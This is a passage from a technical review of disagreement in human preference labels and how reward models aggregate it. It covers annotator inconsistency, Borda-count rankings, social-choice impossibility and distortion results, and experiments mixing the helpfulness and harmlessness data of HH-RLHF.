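| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
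| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Over 75% of disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer took 356 words and the other 53. The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" was unclear, and one answer described a database server while the other gave a command prompt.

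This supports the pooling view's premise that most disagreement isn't about values. But Zhang and colleagues also conclude that most of it reflects individual taste, which undermines the case for averaging because taste doesn't average out as random noise would. Someone who wants 53 words about necklaces will probably want short answers to other questions too. A reward model trained on everyone's labels will favour the majority's preferred length, just as it would favour the majority's values. The better defence of averaging is that little is at stake, since a user can ask for a shorter answer.

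The list of causes may also hide some disagreements about values, because it mainly describes how the answers differ and has no category for answers that recommend opposite actions. If MultiPref had included the question about leaving a secure job for a start-up, a reader might have blamed the split on an unclear prompt, since the user didn't say how much risk they could bear. But Zhang and colleagues drew up the list from pairs they had read, so such clashes can't have been common among those pairs.

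The frequency of disagreements about values depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, and safety contributed to 16% of its sampled disagreements. In one of these, a user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer offered some, and the other said that physical discipline is never acceptable. Which answer a person prefers probably reflects their values. The HelpSteer2 sample had no safety disagreements. The samples are small, so each percentage could be off by several points, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

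### How individual annotators differ

Movva and colleagues looked for disagreement without reading individual pairs. Community Alignment records who gave each label, and many annotators judged enough conversations to reveal their individual tastes. Movva and colleagues used the same regression as in their comparison of datasets, but let each feature's effect vary between annotators:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_{j,a} z_j + \gamma \ell), \qquad \beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

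Here $\beta_{j,a}$ is the effect of feature $j$ on annotator $a$, $\beta_j$ is the average effect, and $\tau_j$ is the spread of annotators around that average. If $\tau_j$ were zero, all annotators would react to the feature in the same way.

| Feature of the answer | Average effect | Spread | Annotators who go against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
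| Drafts text as prose, without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or social critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |

Movva and colleagues estimated the 18% themselves. The other percentages follow from the averages and spreads, under the model's assumption that annotators' tastes form a bell curve.

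By this measure, annotators disagree far more about the choice between paragraphs and lists than about anything else. This is the best evidence for the pooling view's premise, because the answers in Community Alignment came from a model instructed to express diverse values. If value conflicts usually caused more disagreement than formatting, that should have been visible in this dataset.

But features related to values come next, with about three times the spread of the least divisive features, such as whether an answer discusses food. Opinions on paragraphs and lists varied significantly with age, education and gender but not with politics, whereas opinions on sustainability and on cultural or spiritual reflections did vary with politics. Annotators in different countries also differed over answers that promote traditional, cautious choices and answers that stress gradual preparation before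 acting, the two features closest to the start-up question. The published tests show that these groups differ, but not by how much.

Some of this variation may still have little to do with values. Sustainability was often irrelevant to the user's request, so annotators may have differed in how much they minded digressions as well as in how much they cared about the environment.

### Whether reward models notice a split

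In principle, a Bradley–Terry reward model should give two answers very different scores when annotators are unanimous and only slightly different scores when the majority is narrow. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and evaluated them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They also tested two large public reward models on MultiPref.

The gap between a reward model's scores for two responses was no better than guessing at identifying pairs with significant disagreement. On the measure used, 1 means that every divisive pair has a smaller gap than every pair on which annotators agreed, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority votes scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, while those trained on every annotator's label scored 0.44 and 0.49. The public models, Skywork and Nemotron, scored 0.49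 and 0.40.

When a dataset keeps only the majority vote, a three-to-one split looks the same in training as a unanimous vote. Training on every label preserves the split, but the reward model must still predict which new pairs will divide people. If most annotators like detailed answers, it may score a detailed answer far above a short one even where a sizeable minority would prefer the short one.

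A reward model can learn to identify some of these pairs if its output can represent disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict both an average score for each answer and how much annotators' opinions of it vary. It scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 at identifying these pairs, and it predicted preferences about as accurately as the ordinary models. The signal is weak, but without it, developers who pool labels can't tell from the scores where they have overruled a minority, regardless of whether that minority cared about formatting or safety.

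### Natural and constructed disagreement

Researchers often use data designed to contain a lot of disagreement to test methods for handling it. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared three datasets used to train personalised reward models. They counted the pairs on which anyone disagreed, and those on which at least 30% of users disagreed with the majority.

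| Dataset | Users | Any disagreement | At least 30% dissent | Each user's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated people with opposed preferences | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit TL;DR | Five human annotators | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | Eight reward models standing in for people | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

Only Reddit TL;DR, in which people compare summaries of Reddit posts, measures disagreement between humans. Values have little room to matter in such a narrow task, so its figures may understate disagreement in chatbot conversations generally. The simulated users in P-SOUPS almost always disagree because they were assigned opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. Even these conflicts are mostly about what kind of explanation someone wants.

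The last column shows the limit on how much a personalised model can gain. On Reddit TL;DR, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match each annotator at least 81% of the time, so perfect personalisation could improve accuracy by at most 19 percentage points. On P-SOUPS, it could add up to 49 points. The limit is even lower for real annotators because, unlike simulated users, they contradict themselves. Dong and colleagues found that the choice of personalisation method could change performance by as much as 36% when users strongly disagreed, but a developer with ordinary preference data shouldn't expect so large a difference.

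The same caution applies to the Value Conflict Dilemma, where Wang and colleagues store every scenario under two opposed preferences. A good result on this data shows that a method can keep opposed preferences apart when they are consistent and clearly labelled, but not how often ordinary labels contain opposed preferences or how much separating them would help.

### Labels that are wrong or unstable

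Some opposite labels don't reflect a lasting difference of any kind. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs of the same answers, choosing one or calling them equal. The choices implied by the ratings differed from the direct choices on about 60% of 500 pairs.

Most of these differences are mild. In 45% of all pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, while only 14% had opposite winners. But among pairs where both methods produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. The inconsistent pairs also tended to contain answers of similar perceived quality.

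Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one person's choice agreed with the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Ratings and choices agree 63% of the time under the same scoring. If the same people gave both the ratings and the choices, they contradicted themselves about as often as they contradicted each other. If different people gave them, as one of the published examples suggests, much of the inconsistency between ratings and choices may be ordinary disagreement between annotators.

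Repeated judgments by one person avoid this problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave identical answers to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored a routine greeting at 10, 50 and 100. The paper classifies 57% of these cases as "non-attitudes", meaning the annotator had no real preference, and 32% as preferences formed on the spot. For instance, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

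These percentages cover only inconsistent judgments, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels. The categories also depend partly on the subject, since the paper treats every inconsistency about generic content as a non-attitude. Inconsistencies about value-laden content mostly came from preferences formed on the spot, so two annotators who disagree about a moral question one day may agree on it the next.

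Averaging doesn't necessarily remove this instability. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent ones. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent labels can therefore make a reward model trained on pooled labels more permissive, even if no annotator holds permissive values.

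Other researchers compare labels with a model's judgments to find bad ones. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) audited five datasets used for DPO. In four of them, an independent reward model gave the chosen answer the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. The fifth contains only code, where missing features and syntax errors make the better answer easier to identify.

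Djuhera and colleagues then built a new mixture from the five datasets by removing pairs that the reward model ranked in the opposite order to the label, selecting for good prompts and adjusting the balance of tasks. The mixture was 30% smaller than the best original dataset and produced better models, raising the average benchmark score from 54.0 to 56.0 for a Llama model and from 59.6 to 62.1 for a Qwen model. This suggests that many of the excluded labels were unhelpful, although the other changes contributed too. But the benchmarks mainly test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and following instructions, so the scores would hardly change if the filtering had removed a minority's values.

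In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) measured what they call "alignment resistance", the share of pairs in which a reward model still prefers the rejected answer after training on the dataset. This was 26% for a reward model trained on HH-RLHF and other data, down from 43% for an earlier version trained without HH-RLHF. Both versions disagreed with the human label on 18% of pairs, and the later version alone disagreed on another 8%.

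To judge whether the human labels were at fault, Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo mark each answer as helpful or not and as harmless or not. In 73% of pairs, both answers got the same marks. Where the marks differed, they matched the human label on 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. Many of the labels that the reward models failed to learn may therefore be mistakes, or arbitrary choices between similar answers. However, yes-or-no marks are too crude to capture every difference, since two helpful answers can still recommend opposite things.

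Neither method can distinguish a wrong label from an unpopular one. The reward model in the audit was itself trained on preference data, so it probably favors the responses that most annotators would prefer. The sincere labels of a cautious annotator working among mostly bold ones would look like errors. A developer who removed those labels would make the dataset more consistent by discarding the minority's values.

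### Why rare conflicts may matter most

Supporters of the separation and context views can accept that most disagreements are about style, but reply that how often a disagreement occurs is a poor measure of how much it matters. Getting a list instead of a paragraph is a small annoyance, whereas bad advice about quitting a job could cost someone their savings. Changing relatively few labels can also have a large effect, as when Movva and colleagues made a reward model much safer by reversing 1,000 labels in LMArena.

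Value conflicts may also be more common among the sharpest disagreements. Zhang and colleagues used one of their reward models to find the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests, whose answers were most likely to divide people. Of the 50 most divisive prompts, 42% involved a choice between complying and refusing, compared with 4–5% of response pairs with diverging preferences in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The ranking is based on a model's predictions, and people can disagree about a refusal without having opposed values. Still, the result suggests that counting all disagreements together understates how often the serious ones are about what a chatbot should be willing to do.

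The answers that annotators see also limit what they can disagree about. If both answers to the start-up question say to weigh the pros and cons, a bold annotator and a cautious one can differ only over length, format and tone. Movva and colleagues found that answers generated in the usual way, by sampling with some randomness, differ mostly in style, tone and refusals. These differences are close to the classes that Zhang and colleagues found, so the Zhang results may partly reflect how similar the answers were in other respects. That similarity can't be the whole explanation, because formatting was also the most divisive feature in Community Alignment, where the answers did differ in values.

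Supporters of pooling could respond that if value conflicts are rare, developers can write rules for them and leave the rest of the data unchanged. Such rules are sensible for dangerous requests but less useful for career advice, where no single rule suits every user.

### What data would settle it

Several datasets contain more than one judgment per pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four of them, MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, with about 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons each. The users in PersonalLLM are simulated. The other three can show how often people disagree with one another, but to tell whether they disagree about values, we also need to know how often the same person judges the same pair differently.

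Suppose that annotators who see the same pair again a month later change their choice 20% of the time. Two people with the same underlying preference would then also disagree 20% of the time, and two people with opposite preferences would disagree 80% of the time. If the observed rate of disagreement between people is 35%, the share $s$ of pairings with opposite preferences satisfies

$$0.2(1-s) + 0.8s = 0.35,$$

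so $s$ is 25%. The rest of the disagreement would be instability. This assumes that everyone is equally unstable, which a real study would have to check.

The study would also need answers that differ in the value being studied and little else. For the start-up question, researchers could write a bold answer and a cautious one of the same length, format and quality, and for comparison include other pairs that differ only in format. They could measure annotators' attitudes to risk beforehand and ask them to explain their choices afterwards. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends rewording some items and randomising the order of the answers to check whether people are responding to the content.

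Asking annotators for their reasons can reveal misunderstandings that repeating the question misses. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and both may apply their own definition consistently for months. Clearer instructions could resolve that disagreement. If annotators understand the question the same way, and bold and cautious annotators still choose opposite answers a month later, the disagreement is probably about values.

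## What a single score learns from contradictory labels

Annotators may label the same pair of answers in opposite ways because they hold opposed values, prefer different formats, or were careless. The training loss treats these cases alike because the only information it uses from the labels is how many favor each answer. This makes it possible to calculate what a reward model learns from contradictory labels.

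### From a split to a score gap

Suppose that a share $p$ of the labels on a pair prefers A to B, and the rest prefer B to A. If A outscores B by $d$, the average loss on the pair is

$$L(d) = -p\,\log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\,\log \sigma(-d).$$

Its slope is $\sigma(d) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = p$, which gives

$$d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| Share of labels preferring A | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
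|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted score gap | 0 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

If the labels are unanimous, no finite gap is wide enough, so training keeps widening the gap until it ends or a penalty on large scores limits it. The formula assumes that the reward model can give this pair any gap and that no other comparisons affect the two scores.

Training the chatbot can magnify the gap of 0.41. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give either answer. If $\beta$ (the strength of the penalty for straying from that model) is 1, the trained chatbot gives A 60% of the time, matching its share of the labels. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time.

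An even split between answers A and B gives them equal scores, whether half the annotators strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, or nobody cares and everyone picks at random. Either answer is fine for everyone if nobody cares, but when preferences are strong, each answer lets down half the users, and a compromise might be better than either.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that treats preference training as a kind of voting, points out that no method can tell indifferent annotators from annotators with firm, opposed values if each person labels only one comparison. Two comparisons can be enough. If each annotator judges two dilemmas that both set a bold answer against a cautious one, indifferent people will take the same side twice about half the time, and people with firm, opposed values will do so nearly always.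 The survey describes proofs that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of preferences. This requires the dataset to record which labels came from the same person.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

Labels also leave out how much people care. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer A, leaving for the start-up, by 1 unit, while 45% prefer B, staying in the secure job, by 5 units. On average, B is better by $0.45 \times 5 - 0.55 \times 1 = 1.70$ units. This calculation assumes that we can compare one person's units with another's, which is contestable but necessary for any claim about average benefit.

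What the reward model learns depends on how annotators turn their preferences into choices.

| How annotators choose | Labels for A | Fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone always picks their favourite | 55% | A leads by 0.20 |
| Each group follows the logistic rule | 40.5% | B leads by 0.38 |

Under the logistic rule, someone who prefers A by 1 unit picks it 73.1% of the time, and someone who prefers B by 5 units picks A 0.7% of the time. The share of labels for A is therefore $0.55 \times 0.731 + 0.45 \times 0.007 = 0.405$. A single score fit to these labels correctly ranks B above A, but the gap between them is less than a quarter of the average preference gap.

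The order is right only because the majority is inconsistent. People with a mild preference fairly often pick the answer they like less, and this inconsistency is the only sign in the labels of how strong a preference is. Annotators who choose on principle may be consistent even when they have little at stake, so the strength of a preference may be hardest to detect in disagreements about values.

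Wavering doesn't always help enough, because the logistic curve flattens out. A preference of 5 units already produces the same choice 99.3% of the time, so a preference of 50 units has almost no additional effect on the labels. If the majority preferred A by 3 units, 52.7% of labels would favour A and the reward model would score A 0.11 higher than B, although B would still be better on average by 0.60. In this example, the reward model wrongly ranks A above B whenever the majority's preference is between about 2.2 and 4.1 units.

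A better algorithm can't fix this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with an example in which one answer is worth 0 to everyone and a second is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half. The second answer is better on average, but if its values change to 1 and −3, it is worse on average. If people always pick the answer they value more, the labels split evenly in both cases, so any algorithm must give the same ranking in both and be wrong in one of them. Halpern and colleagues add that the problem remains when people choose probabilistically, unless the probability rises linearly with the strength of the preference.

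### Why the ranking follows the Borda count

With three or more answers, the scores have to fit several comparisons at once. The main theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues describes the result. The Borda count of an answer is its average chance of beating the others:

$$\text{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers to the prompt, and $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of labels that prefer $y$ to $z$, regardless of who gave them or why. The theorem is that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks one answer above another exactly when the first has a higher Borda count. This assumes that there are unlimited labels, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

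Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the lowest loss, the slope with respect to each answer's score is zero, which means that

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z).$$

The wins that the scores predict for each answer therefore match the wins it actually gets. Answers with higher scores have more predicted wins, so they also have more actual wins. When Halpern and colleagues drop the assumption that comparisons are equally frequent, the Borda count gives more weight to the rivals that appear more often.

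The Borda count follows the majority when there are only two answers, but with three it can go against the majority, as *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates with five people ranking colours. The same votes could arise on the start-up question if C is to leave with a year's savings. Three cautious annotators rank B first, then C, then A. Two bolder ones rank C first, then A, then B. C therefore wins 7 comparisons, B 6 and A 2, so the reward model ranks C first, although three of the five annotators would rather stay. Solving for the scores puts C ahead of B by 0.31, which predicts that 58% of people prefer C to B, when only 40% do.

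C wins only because the dataset includes A. Everyone prefers C to A, which raises C's average. Without A, B would beat C by three votes to two. Whether a one-sided answer outscores a compromise can therefore depend on which other answers are in the dataset.

Which answer comes first can also depend on how many versions of each answer there are. If annotators compared four wordings of B instead of one, and were evenly divided between them, each wording would collect 13.5 wins to C's 13, and staying would come first. Halpern and colleagues think this worry is realistic because language models tend to write many paraphrases of the same few answers. They describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. The resulting ranking still depends on how someone chooses to measure similarity.

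The Borda count can rank answers differently from their average benefit, even when every majority prefers the answer with the higher average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three answers where this happens.

| Answer | Value to each person | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive | 10 to 60% of people, 0 to the rest | 6 | 60% |
| Pleasant | 3 to 90%, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
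| Dull | 2 to everyone | 2 | 25% |

The divisive answer has the highest average value and beats each of the others with 60% of the vote. But the pleasant answer ranks first because it beats the dull one with 90%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the difference by showing that the Borda count replaces an answer's value to each person with its position in that person's ranking, then averages the positions. A person's top-ranked answer counts the same whether it would change their life or is only slightly better than the rest. This is why, in their college-admissions example, the few students who badly need to hear about a grant are outweighed by the many who would mildly prefer not to. The researchers also note that ignoring the strength of preferences can be a safeguard, since giving extra weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

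The two rankings agree if hidden influences affect every answer independently and in the same random way. They can differ when an influence affects some answers much more than others, as poverty does with information about grants. They can also differ when an influence pushes two answers in opposite directions, as an appetite for risk does with A and B.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, *distributional preference learning*, has the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the predicted chance that A beats B is

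$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the other version, the model assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores.

This model can't learn the spreads from an even split between A and B, because equal means predict 50% whatever the spreads are. It can learn them from comparisons with other answers. For example, a mediocre answer would lose to A most of the time if everyone liked A, but only about half the time if half the annotators loved A and the others hated it. The formula also treats the two scores as independent, which is wrong when annotators have opposed values, because the people who like A most like B least.

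Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF. They found that reward models could infer the objective from the prompt, as Bai and colleagues had suggested. To prevent this, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective, which made the experiment a harsher test of mixing than the original dataset would have been.

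The researchers trained reward models from Meta's Llama-2-7B language model and tested them on 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, the reward models scored a safe answer and a harmful one. The researchers also measured how often the models agreed with human judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
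|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious scoring | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious scoring | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious scoring rates each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range, so an answer that pleases some annotators and appals others gets a low score. It lowered the mean-and-spread model's accuracy on helpfulness from 68.4% to 66.4%. It also switched enough verdicts to the safe answer that the mean-and-spread model beat the ordinary model trained on both kinds of data by 9 prompts out of 187, and the ten-score model beat it by 22. The 9-prompt improvement could easily be chance.

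The predicted spreads also showed the mixing. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of variation in scores that the answers themselves explained, and attributed the rest to hidden context. For the mean-and-spread model, this share was 89% on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data and 53% on both together. The ten-score model gave lower figures (63%, 53% and 41%), so the shares are useful for comparing datasets but not as absolute values.

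Cautious scoring makes sense when the answers that divide people are dangerous. But on the start-up question, it would penalise both one-sided answers and favour one that upsets nobody, such as a list of pros and cons.

### What one score cannot satisfy

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove what they call an impossibility result. They suppose that annotators belong to groups, that each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model, and that scores are weighted sums of fixed features of the answers. With unlimited data, the parameters $\phi^*$ learned from the pool differ from the parameters $\phi_u^*$ that suit group $u$ by at least

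$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the labels, $D$ is an upper limit on the size of the features, and $\epsilon$ measures how much more distinctive the group's preferences are than the other groups'. The smaller and more unusual a group is, the larger the minimum error. A second step shows that a chatbot trained on the pooled scores must also serve the group worse than one trained for that group alone.

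"Impossibility" is a strong word for the finding that no shared chatbot, however its developers train it, can suit two groups with different preferences as well as a separate chatbot for each would. Defenders of pooling already accept that. The more useful part of the result is that the minimum error grows as a group's share shrinks.

Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on labels from two groups of GPT-4-simulated users with different preferences, and varied the size of the groups.

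| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage occurs by the time the majority is twice the size of the minority. A developer might not notice, because overall accuracy would be 68.6% at 1:1 and 68.9% at 10:1 if the test data contained the groups in the same proportions as the training data.

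Their remedy is to train a reward model for each group and then train the chatbot to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. They don't need to know the groups in advance, because the algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their labels, retrains the models and repeats. In a small test, 80% of the labels favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. Those two aims are compatible, though, so this is easier than finding one piece of advice that suits both bold and cautious people.

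Finding the worst-off group also requires comparing scores between groups. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged but can change which group looks worst off. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a weighted sum of the groups' scores, plus a constant, is the only way of combining them that avoids this kind of ambiguity. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group therefore has to choose a common scale, because the labels don't determine one.

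Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that Bradley–Terry training can fail two basic standards for voting rules when scores are weighted sums of fixed features, even if every annotator ranks every answer. The first standard, *Pareto optimality*, requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer ranks higher. The second, *pairwise majority consistency*, requires that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can express that ranking, training produces it.

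A reward model could contradict a unanimous preference. Suppose the only features are boldness and detail. One answer is very bold, another is moderately bold and equally detailed, and a third has neither quality. A 60% majority ranks them from boldest to least bold, and the minority ranks them in reverse. Evenly spaced scores fit these labels best, and the model produces them with a weight of about 0.27 on boldness and zero on detail.

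We now add a near-copy of each answer, making the copy of the third slightly less bold and slightly more detailed than the original. The minority prefers this copy because it is less bold, and the majority prefers it because they care mainly about detail. But the model ranks it below the original because it rewards only boldness. The unanimous preference barely affects the weights because the two answers are so similar.

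That similarity also makes the proof less important in practice, since confusing two nearly identical answers does little harm. Real reward models usually learn their features as well, though Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy later showed the failure extends to richer kinds of model. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods.

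They also show that replacing individual labels with majority votes restores majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. They propose a more elaborate rule that satisfies both. It fills the ranking from the top with the answers that win the most majority contests, while respecting every unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that violates these two standards less often than Bradley–Terry training.

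The same mathematics applies to labels that combine several criteria. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats principles such as helpfulness and low toxicity as the voters. A reward model that violated Pareto optimality would then prefer an answer that is worse by every principle.

### The case for pooling in social choice theory

The Borda count is a respectable voting rule and may suit a shared chatbot. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favours broadly acceptable answers over those that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. In the example with five annotators, it selected leaving with a year's savings, which nobody ranked last. The usual criticism is that this rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also notes that the rule can give too little weight to a majority's intense preference and favour an answer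 that many people merely find acceptable.

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why preference training works so well when it violates so many standards for voting rules. They answer that the violations depend on several people labelling the same pair, whereas in practice each pair usually has one label. They prove that with one label per pair, the reward model respects majorities. In particular, an answer that beats every other answer in a majority vote (a *Condorcet winner*) gets the highest score.

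The proof is sound, but when each pair has only one label, the "majority" is one person. Suppose a randomly chosen member of the group of five labels each pair in the start-up example. Staying is the Condorcet winner among the five, but it wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time. Leaving with savings wins both of its own 40% of the time, and otherwise the labels form a cycle. The reward model fits the labels it gets, but they may not represent the group. Reward models also generalise between similar prompts, so labels on many versions of the same dilemma may act like repeated votes on one pair, and the model would then rank the options by Borda count again.

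For pairs with several labels, Xiao and colleagues propose training on the majority vote. This ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority vote, a method called the Copeland rule. It would rank staying first in the example, as three of the five annotators want. But narrow majorities then look unanimous, as in any dataset that keeps only majority votes. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that preference training fails their own standard of *group preference matching*, which concerns fairness between subgroups.

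A simpler condition is that the pooled preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a Condorcet winner then always exists and that preference training finds it. Pooling groups with opposed preferences can easily break this condition, even if each group's preferences fit the model.

Other defences of pooling depend on how much average benefit it gives up. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this loss as *distortion*, the average benefit users would get from the best possible chatbot divided by the average benefit they get from the trained one. A distortion of 2 means users get half the benefit they could have had. The analysis assumes that people choose probabilistically, because the results are much worse if everyone always picks their favourite.

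In Halpern and colleagues' summary of the worst cases, each answer's value to a person lies between 0 and 1, and $k$ measures how reliably people pick the answer they value more. When $k$ is large and nothing penalises the chatbot for straying from its starting model, the worst-case distortion of preference training is at least about $k$ and at most proportional to $k^2$. No method that gets one comparison per annotator can guarantee a distortion below about $k/2$, so much of the possible loss comes from the limited information in the labels and would also occur with any other method trained on them.

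*Nash learning from human feedback* does reach that limit. It uses no scores and looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in a vote. However, it doesn't protect minorities, because it always gives the Condorcet winner when there is one. In the start-up example, it would always advise people to stay.

The strongest recent defence is the 2026 conference paper *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*. It proves that preference training can produce a chatbot nearly as useful on average as the best possible one if the answers in the training data are distributed like those the chatbot gave before training. If the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the difference is extreme. Developers can roughly match the distributions by having annotators compare the chatbot's own answers. Combining public datasets makes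 this harder because their answers come from many other models.

This is a good answer to the claim that diverse preferences make pooled training useless. But a group can be badly served even when the average benefit is high. For example, a policy that gives 90% of users a benefit of 1 and the rest nothing has a higher average (0.90) than one that gives everyone 0.85.

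## Measured effects of mixing on reward models

Calculations based on contradictory labels apply when annotators label the same pair in opposite ways. This almost never happens in HH-RLHF, because its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons use different prompts. If mixing the two still harms a reward model, it must be because the model applies what it learned from one kind of prompt to the other. Only experiments can show how much this happens.

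### One dataset, three reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova ran the most direct experiment. They started from six small language models, three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 (from 2019) and three of the newer SmolLM2. They trained three reward models from each: a helpful one on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a harmless one on the harmlessness part, and a mixed one on both. They repeated the training with three random seeds, for a total of 54 reward models.

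The mixed models were trained on all the data used to train the specialist models, but that data contained more comparisons for helpfulness than for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues count about 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

Tanwar and Atanasova measured how well the models predicted held-out labels of the kind they had trained on. They also tested every model on 25 tasks from three public benchmarks (RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench). They count the 17 tasks on chat, reasoning and following instructions as helpfulness, and the eight on safety as harmlessness. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The specialists' figure for HH-RLHF is the simple average of the helpful and harmless models' accuracies.

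| Starting model | HH-RLHF: specialists | HH-RLHF: mixed | Harmlessness tasks: harmless | Harmlessness tasks: mixed | Helpfulness tasks: helpful | Helpfulness tasks: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124M) | 69.7 | 64.9 | 70.5 | 57.3 | 47.9 | 46.6 |
| GPT-2 medium (355M) | 71.7 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 61.9 | 49.9 | 50.4 |
| GPT-2 large (774M) | 70.6 | 64.7 | 70.5 | 58.9 | 48.1 | 46.2 |
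| SmolLM2-135M | 70.5 | 64.4 | 69.3 | 50.7 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 72.5 | 68.5 | 71.1 | 62.8 | 52.8 | 51.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 74.1 | 73.2 | 72.5 | 72.1 | 58.3 | 57.8 |

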